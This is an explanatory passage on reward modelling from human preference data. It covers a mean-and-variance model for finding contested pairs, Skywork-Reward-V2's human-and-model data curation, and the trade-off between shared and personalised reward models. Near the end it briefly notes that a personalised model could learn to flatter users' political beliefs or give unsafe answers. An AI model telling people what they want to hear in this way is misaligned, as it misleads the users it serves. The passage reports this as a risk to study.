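The mean-and-variance model that Zhang and colleagues propose gives each answer two numbers. The mean μ is the average reward across raters, and the standard deviation σ is how much raters differ. (This σ is a number, not the logistic function.) Each rater's preference is a random draw from a bell curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B, variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

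The correlation ρ accounts for the possibility that raters who like one answer may also like a similar one. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ in proportion to the share of raters who declared a tie.

The model counts a draw between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a draw from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant one. Negative draws count for B in the same way. These are the predictions for two pairs with the same mean difference of 1:

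| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

In the first pair, nearly everyone either prefers A or sees a tie. In the second, a large group strongly prefers A and a smaller group strongly prefers B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares match the raters' labels as closely as possible.

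Ties and strength ratings are needed to estimate the mean difference and the standard deviation separately. If raters could only choose A or B, the share choosing A would depend only on the first divided by the second. A difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 would predict 69% for A, and so would a difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the model trained only on which answer won, and it was worse at finding contested pairs and much less accurate at predicting preferences.

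Contested pairs are identified by a small difference in means relative to the standard deviations. AUROC measures how well this works. It is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is the share of raters' choices that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
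|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winner only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, ties and strength | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model detects contested pairs better than Bradley-Terry without losing accuracy. But its AUROC is 0.615, which means that when it compares a contested pair with an uncontested one, it ranks them the wrong way round almost four times in ten. The model is good enough to help choose which pairs should get more labels, but too unreliable for deleting pairs automatically.

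Zhang and colleagues also used the model in the last row to search WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, for divisive prompts. Of the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, 21 led some models to comply and others to refuse, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked the user to clarify, and that model lost in five. They suggest removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability, because the result depends on which side of a dispute the judge takes.

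### Skywork's curation with people and models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent curation project, handles contested pairs mainly by avoiding them. It collected 40 million existing preference pairs, most with text written by language models, and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, language models described each pair's task, how objective and controversial it was, what a user would want, and how to judge the pair. Human annotators checked the descriptions and labelled a trusted set of pairs, using search engines and language models where necessary. Liu and colleagues then trained a reward model and looked for its mistakes on the trusted set. For each mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. Language models labelled these after seeing related examples with human labels. The team repeated the cycle eight times.

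The second stage used no new human labels. A reward model trained only on the trusted set helped check the remaining pairs. One way of accepting a pair required its original label to match the preference of that model and of either a language model or the best reward model from the first stage.

Human work made the largest difference. In a test of one cycle, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A second test compared ways of working, starting from a score of 71.0:

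| What the annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also the description and guidelines for the pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The same annotators used each method on a different set of pairs, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be chance. The last gain is too large to be chance, and it suggests that much of what looks like poor judgment is a lack of time, information or expertise that better tools can make up for.

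These tools help less when there is no fact to check. When Liu and colleagues had the trusted set relabelled, people without language models matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models given similar human-labelled examples matched 93% and 84%. The original annotators also used language models and followed guidelines that language models had drafted, so the models' higher agreement may partly reflect a standard they shared with those annotators.

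About 74% of the pairs were classed as low in controversy, 20% as medium and 6% as high. Annotators worked on the objective, uncontroversial pairs first, and discarded pairs when they could not decide which answer was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority preferences. Annotators followed guidelines written for each pair instead of expressing their own tastes, so the data is of little use for studying how tastes vary.

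Their 8-billion-parameter model nevertheless correctly predicted 77.3% of about 16,000 votes by ordinary users on Arena, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models. Curation therefore did not make the model worse at predicting typical preferences, but this average over all voters could hide worse predictions for some of them.

The project was also fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels for between $10,000 and $70,000, not counting unpaid work by the researchers or the cost of running the models.

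### One shared reward or several

A shared reward model is easiest to defend when individual taste should not override a common standard. Arena's voters often preferred unsafe answers to refusals, and a model personalised to those voters would learn to give unsafe answers. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on such votes and recalculated Arena's rankings, the scores of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A shared reward applies one standard to everyone and lets outsiders examine it, although someone must still decide whose preferences count.

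A shared reward also makes better use of limited data. MultiPref has about 40,000 judgments from 227 raters, or about 175 each, which is very little for training a separate model for each person. Many datasets don't record who gave each label, so they can't be used to train individual models.

The case for separate rewards is strongest when people have stable tastes that conflict. If some people want paragraphs and others want lists, a reward averaged over both may suit neither group. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues also found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant features such as formatting. They report no figures and describe the finding as understudied, but it is plausible because when the real preferences cancel out, any small regularity left in the labels has more influence on the reward model.

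Movva and colleagues show how to combine the two approaches. They keep one model for everyone and let only selected tastes vary between raters. For rater a, the chance of choosing answer A is

P(A) = σ(α + β_a z + γℓ)

Here z is how much more A has of some feature, such as paragraphs instead of lists, than B does, and ℓ is the difference in length. The coefficients α and γ are the same for everyone, while β_a is the rater's own taste. Each β_a starts at the average for all raters and moves away only as that rater's choices provide evidence, so one unusual choice has little effect.

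In Community Alignment, annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. The standard deviation of β_a was 0.42 for this feature and 0.22 for the next most variable. Movva and colleagues estimated the average taste from the less active half of the annotators, then estimated β_a for each of the others from up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved the AUROC for predicting the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were used, choosing ones whose answers differed sharply in format improved the predictions.

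The gain is small, partly because only one feature varied. A model that learned every difference between people might predict their choices better, but it could also learn to tell them what they already believe about politics. Movva and colleagues therefore suggest that developers first find out which preferences vary, then decide which are safe to personalise. That decision is easy for formatting. But a person's wish for agreement or for unsafe answers may be just as stable, and no statistical test can determine whether a model should satisfy it.
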